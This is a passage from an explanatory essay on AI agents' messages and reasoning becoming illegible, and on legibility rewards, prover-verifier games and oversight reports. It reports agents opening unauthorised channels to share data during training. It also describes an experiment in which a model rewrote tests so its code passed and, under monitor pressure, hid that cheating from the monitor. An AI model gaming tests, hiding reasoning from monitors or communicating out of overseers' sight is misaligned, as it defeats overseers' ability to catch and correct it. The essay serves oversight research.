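| Missing context | "No B. This is concerning." | the earlier messages, which show that B is a teammate who hasn't answered |
| Ordinary jargon | "ACK" for "acknowledgement" | a glossary, or a reader who works in computing |
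| Language drift | possibly "binding the forge" | many uses of the phrase to compare, if its meaning is steady |

The causes can combine. The investigators misread "PHASEONE" mainly because they lacked context, but the format made the mistake easier, since a name looks like any other word in a message written entirely in capitals.

The first message on the main board combines three of them: `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. In programming, a "consumer" is a part of a program that uses what another part produces. The agent was asking for ideas because nothing in its target program used the output it had hoped to exploit. A programmer might guess what "consumer" means but would still need to know the task to understand the message.

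Other agents often seemed to understand messages like this immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that they already had the context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. That would let agents understand each other's messages better than people could, even if the agents had no private code. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the research model wasn't the only model that could read the board, though two models from the same company may have much in common.

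A few unexplained phrases among tens of thousands of messages are weak evidence of language drift. "Binding the forge", for example, could have a shifted meaning, refer to an earlier exchange or just be awkward shorthand. The raw traces also contain clipped phrases such as "Need decide", even though a trace doesn't have to fit into a directory name, so some of the agents' terseness may be a habit they already had. But people write clipped notes too, and none of the published excerpts looks like o3's runs of "disclaim illusions". The investigators chose excerpts for what they revealed about the attack, so they may have left out stranger ones.

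### Had reward already shaped the habit?

The agents had begun learning to communicate before that week, because OpenAI had trained the research model for collaboration between agents, among other things. OpenAI's frontier models learn to use an official tool that lets an agent start helpers, divide up the work and exchange information with them.

During training, agents occasionally also found unofficial channels, even when the official tool was switched off. An agent wrote the May note during a training run because it needed a file it couldn't reach and guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it. Starting the next day, other agents found similar notes and began adding their own. OpenAI says training reinforced the use of improvised channels, and believes the habit grew out of practice with the official tool.

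OpenAI also searched the records of one training run for unauthorised communication. The overall rate stayed fairly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, rose sharply. To illustrate what it saw, OpenAI made up a message that an agent might hide in a web address: "agent-07: answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?" The message is terse and full of symbols, but easy to read.

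Reward could therefore have shaped how the agents wrote as well as whether they wrote. If a clipped request in capitals got a useful answer, training would have reinforced that style along with the request, as with "lantern" in the multiplication example.

Training may have rewarded clarity unevenly. Agents that were supposed to work alone probably earned reward only for their own tasks, so an agent would gain from being clear when it asked for a file, but not when it answered another agent's question. When agents use the official tool, however, a clear answer helps to finish a shared job.

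OpenAI's figures measure how often agents communicated, not whether their wording changed. To attribute even the oddest messages on the board to reward, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after the training, with the same tasks and the same limits on its messages. If the earlier version also wrote joined-up capitals in directory names, the format would be the likely cause. If it fitted plainer messages into the same space, training would be a better explanation.

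OpenAI has since locked away the research model, so a new test is unlikely. But OpenAI could also look for changes in vocabulary in the training records it has already used.

### "Claudish"

Users have been complaining about strange language in text that Claude writes for people. They call it "Claudish", a name that the personal blog slhck.info (2026) tentatively credits to the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick. The blog describes three levels of Claudish. The first is stock phrases, such as "Honest caveat". The second is compressed half-sentences in which nouns pile up as adjectives. One that exasperated the blogger begins "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link".

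At the third level, Claude loses track of what its reader knows. For example, when asked to correct a report, it may label a finding "Retracted" in the new version, which confuses readers who never saw the old one. This is the missing-context problem again, and it can occur in ordinary English.

Sullivan and Koller treat Claudish as language drift that has reached users. They reprint the sentence "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge ("land" is programmers' slang for "merge"). The sentence looks compressed, but it makes the same point twice and is longer than the plain version.

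The example comes from a Claudish-to-English translator by Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Deng explains that many of the words already exist in some technical field, but Claude is distinctive in how often it uses them, how it combines them, and how much it packs into a sentence. On this account, Claudish is mostly ordinary jargon from more fields than any one reader knows. It can still count as drift, because using real words far too often also departs from normal usage.

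Deng has caught himself calling things "byte-identical" and has noticed other people in technology picking up such expressions too. If that continues, some Claudish will become ordinary human usage, and a comparison with current human writing will show less drift even if the models haven't changed.

The blogger at slhck.info suspects that Claude's reasoning has "spilled over" into its answers, because the second level seems more common after long stretches of reasoning or tool use. If so, Claudish would show a habit of private reasoning spreading to text meant for a reader, which would support the inference from traces to messages. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as dense and heavy in jargon, which fits this idea.

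Other explanations also fit. After hours of work, a model has a lot of its own technical text in its context and may continue in the same style. The blogger also finds Claudish very common in first replies, and suggests that training on code edits taught Claude to describe changes instead of writing for a new reader. All of this is based on one user's impressions. A better test would be to count the same expressions in traces, early answers and late answers.

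The style may already be fading. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's announcement that testers found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 clearer than earlier Fable and Mythos models. If so, more capable models don't have to write worse Claudish. But the testers were human, and a model could become clearer to people without changing how it writes to other agents.

### A team with a channel of its own

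Developers also build large teams of agents that are meant to share information. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic of 1,000 agents running an early version of that model. The agents had general tools and a shared database, and worked under several layers of safety controls. They reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents running an earlier model had first completed in September.

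A database entry can hold whole sentences, with separate fields for details such as the sender and the time. Agents that write to a database have less reason to write like the agents on OpenAI's board, so the channel would be a less likely explanation for clipped or coded entries.

The task also matters. Agents write a formal proof in a language a computer can check, so if one agent misunderstands another and gets a step wrong, the check should fail. The computer doesn't check their plans, warnings or notes about who is doing what. The agents could fill the database with notes that no outsider could follow and still produce a correct proof, as long as they understood each other well enough to finish it.

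## What can keep messages readable, and what does it cost?

Developers can influence whether agents' messages become illegible. They can penalize a model for departing from a reference model's wording, add a readability term to the reward as *Optima* does, or have new models imitate a drifted agent only briefly. They can also reward readable language directly, as DeepSeek did when R1's reasoning mixed English with Chinese.

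### A reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is the share of a trace's words that are in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

A 200-word trace with ten Chinese words scores 0.95 if the question is in English. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward.

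Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1. A right answer with the mixed trace then earns 1.95, while a wrong answer with a pure English trace earns 1. Correctness therefore counts for much more than language on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. On questions that it always gets right, only the language score differs between attempts. If four correct attempts score 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95 for language, DeepSeek's formula gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two had been right and two wrong. A small difference in the language reward can therefore have a strong effect on training once the model reliably answers correctly.

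DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. The model's language consistency stayed steady with the reward but declined during training without it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable traces.

That loss was found in one small model, on only one of two kinds of task, so it isn't a general consequence of making messages readable. The reward also measures something narrower than readability, since "disclaim disclaim illusions" would score a perfect 1. In other experiments, including those with Lee and colleagues' translation agents and *Optima*'s agents, constraining the wording improved results. Sullivan and Koller's third theorem applies only to the best possible reward, which real training runs don't reach.

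### Why developers hesitate to grade reasoning

Developers could go further and have another model grade every trace for clarity, or discard unclear traces before training on them. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* asks why they don't. Someone guesses in reply that developers filter lightly and think heavy filtering is too risky.

A 2025 OpenAI experiment shows the risk. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks that required it to pass a set of tests. The model could cheat by editing the tests. GPT-4o looked for signs of cheating in the model's reasoning traces, without seeing its actions.

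When the reward depended only on the tests, the model cheated more and more, and it wrote about this so openly that the monitor eventually caught nearly every case. The researchers then changed the reward so that the model had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. This model cheated less and wrote more real solutions, but it still cheated often, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one trace, the model weighs a few strategies and names files to look at in clear English, then rewrites a test so that the test passes whatever the code does.

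Early in training, the penalised model found more real solutions than the unpenalised one and cheated no more. The hidden cheating grew later, and the researchers noticed only because they had built tasks in which they could detect cheating without reading the trace. Developers usually have no such check. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against training strongly on traces, even if the resulting models are slightly weaker or more expensive to run, a sacrifice they call a monitorability tax.

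The monitor in this experiment penalised signs of cheating rather than odd wording. A grader that marked down only words like "marinade" would give the model less reason to hide anything, and the experiment didn't test one. But a commenter under 1a3orn's post warns that penalising odd wording could make traces look more legible without making them more meaningful.

### Grading messages instead

Developers have less reason to hesitate over grading messages than over grading traces, since they already train models' outputs to suit readers. If they grade the messages but not the traces, an overseer can still check the messages against the traces. However, Baker and colleagues note that training on outputs can also affect traces.

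A grader can still reward the wrong thing. Suppose the inspector from the pump game could write either "I skipped the pressure test, so the seal may fail" or "Pump checked and in good order". Both are clear. A grader that looks for a good report may prefer the second, and the inspector will then learn to leave out bad news. If the grader judges only whether an outsider could understand the message, the two should score the same.

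Even then, the message alone doesn't show whether the inspector checked the pump, or whether the mechanic reads "good order" as an outsider would. A more demanding grader could predict from the message what the receiver will do, then compare the prediction with what the receiver does. That would catch some private meanings that look like ordinary English, such as "Mike has a hat" in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game.

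*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that monitoring can push agents towards secret codes if the overseer's constraints conflict with the agents' objectives. Rewarding clear wording should be safer than penalising forbidden content, because agents that lose nothing by being understood have no motive to use a code. But overseers read messages partly to stop certain behaviour, and an agent that earns reward from that behaviour has a motive to hide it, even if it writes clearly about everything else.

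### Writing for a weaker reader

A developer can reward text that a particular reader can use, instead of defining clarity. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The model's written solution was both its working and the text that people had to judge, so it was partly like a trace and partly like a message.

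OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model that was first trained only to get the right answer, with a small penalty for departing from a reference model. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They were slower and made nearly twice as many errors with the trained model's solutions as with those it had written before training. This is unusually direct evidence that rewarding results can make text harder for people to use, and the penalty didn't prevent it.

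The alternative was a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. It ran in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, from a mixture of right and wrong solutions by earlier provers.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
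3. The new solutions go into the verifier's next lesson, so a trick that worked in one round should stop working in the next.

The sneaky role keeps the verifier from accepting a solution because of its style. In one sneaky solution, Aliya is 3 and Shawna is three times as old, but the prover calculates Shawna's age as "3 * 5 = 15". The layout is tidy and every other step follows. When the researchers dropped the roles and rewarded any solution the verifier accepted, they found no clear benefit for human readers, though that test with people had design flaws.

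The reward put clarity ahead of correctness. For each problem, it compared the verifier's score for a solution with the batch average. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scored 0.5 above average got a reward of 0.5, and a wrong one with the same score got −0.5. Any solution that scored below average got −1, even if it was correct.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge those from before training. But the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as it had with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. They suspect their estimate of it is too high, because the model had to use the same text to solve the problem and to explain it.

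The size of the verifier also mattered. The game worked well when the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. With a verifier ten times smaller than that, training became unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have helped. Still, agents often work with copies of themselves, and having to satisfy an equally capable reader may do little to keep their text readable for people. A developer who wants readable text may have to include a weaker reader on purpose.

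Splitting the work between two models seems to avoid most of the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a solver trained only to get the right answer and a translator that rewrites the solver's work so that a weaker verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
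| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model doing both jobs, much as in Kirchner and colleagues' game | 22.3% |

The last row probably makes the ordinary game look worse than it is. Kim and Lee point out that the single model couldn't reason before it wrote its proof, which could explain much of the gap. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

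An agent could likewise reason in any form and have a translator write its messages. If the overseer gets the translation and the other agent gets the original, the two agents can still use a private code. If the other agent gets only the translation, a code works only if it survives the rewriting. Kim and Lee's translator is only required to preserve the final answer, so it may give a neat argument that the solver never used. A translator for agents would have to preserve everything that matters in a message, which is usually more than one thing. It would also require running a second model for every message.

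### Certifying words one at a time

Schoenegger and colleagues propose leaving the agents' training alone and testing which words two agents use alike. The agents may then use only those words when it matters. For each word, the test works as follows:

1. Show both agents the same events, such as a set of social media posts, and ask whether the word applies. Each agent can answer yes, no or neither.
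2. Record every answer in a public ledger, so that an outsider can check the result.
3. Count the events on which both gave a definite answer, $k$, and those on which they contradicted each other, $c$.
4. Calculate how high the true rate of contradiction could plausibly be. Certify the word if this figure is below a threshold and the agents both gave definite answers often enough.

Step 4 is necessary because a short run of agreement can be luck. The calculation uses the Wilson upper bound:

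$$u = \frac{c + z^2/2 + z\sqrt{c(k-c)/k + z^2/4}}{k + z^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose two agents compare 100 posts and contradict each other once over "spam". The three terms on top are then 1, about 1.35 and about 2.12, and dividing their sum by 102.7 gives an upper bound of about 4.4%. With a threshold of 5%, "spam" passes. With two contradictions, the bound is 5.9% and the word fails. Even two agents that never contradict each other need at least 52 comparisons to certify a word.

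In simulations, two agents had six words for colours. The researchers varied how much the agents differed in what they meant by the words, and added random errors to their answers.

| How the agents' meanings compare | Disagreement using all words | Disagreement using certified words | Words certified, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different for some words | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
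| Random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The last row shows the largest improvement, but it leaves the agents with almost no words to use. In 95 of its 100 runs, the test certified no words at all. That result is correct for agents with random meanings, and a developer who saw it would at least know not to connect them. The first row shows a less obvious drawback. On average, more than a third of these agents' words failed the test, even though the agents meant exactly the same things and differed only through the random errors.

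The researchers also tried the test on two copies of a small Qwen model, which they had fine-tuned to moderate content by somewhat different standards. Only two of the six words, "benign" and "sensitive", passed. Restricting the agents to those two cut disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%. But the final check used 50 posts, which gives at most 100 comparisons for two words, so the 2.6% can represent only two or three contradictions. The agents also lost "harmful" and "escalate", which moderators would struggle to work without.

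Meanings can change after certification, so Schoenegger and colleagues propose repeating the test at intervals. In another simulation, one word's meaning changed after the agents certified it, and disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting removed the word and brought disagreement back to about 2%. The agents can then try to recover the word by adopting the usage of whichever agent has given more definite answers about it.

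Agreement between two agents doesn't guarantee that people share the meaning. If the inspector and the mechanic both use "heat" for a leak, they will agree every time and the word will pass the test. Having one agent adopt the other's usage could even spread a private meaning. The obvious fix is to replace one of the agents with a person. For thirty suspicious words, roughly as many as o3 had, that person would have to make at least 1,560 judgements, which is a few days' work.

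The test has other weaknesses that a human judge wouldn't fix. It covers only single words, so two agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". It also assumes that agents answer honestly when questioned, and that their answers match how they use the words in real messages.

### Would developers pay?

DeepSeek accepted a slight drop in performance to make R1's traces readable, but people could see those traces and preferred them readable. Customers have less reason to read what agents write to each other, and may care only whether the agents finish the job.

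Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, charities and universities for *Loss of Oversight*, a report that UK AISI published in May 2026. They conclude from the interviews and the research literature that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to weaken unless someone acts. The pressures they expect include larger training runs, more independent agents and new ways of building models. Taylor explains in a summary for LessWrong that AI systems now communicate with each other in text, which helps overseers. The report recommends that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible.

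UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists communication between agents as one of four places where overseers can look for trouble. It reports that experts disagree about whether models will come to reason entirely in internal states that people can't read. If they do, developers may be tempted to let agents exchange those states as well. Rewards for clear wording would not help with those exchanges, because they would contain no words.

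*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes how competition gives developers a reason to abandon written reasoning, since models that reason without text could be cheaper to run and more capable. Most leading developers seem to value traces that overseers can monitor, but each may hesitate to preserve them without some assurance that its rivals will do the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its less monitorable traces, and the company drew considerable scrutiny for disclosing the decline. Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its traces are still legible.

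Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five measures with each new model, including a legibility score from 0 to 4 like the one Emmons and colleagues used. Publishing the scores would make a decline embarrassing and show each company what its rivals were doing. But all five measures concern reasoning traces, so they wouldn't reveal whether anyone outside the team can follow the messages a developer's agents write. The same 0-to-4 scale would work for those messages too.
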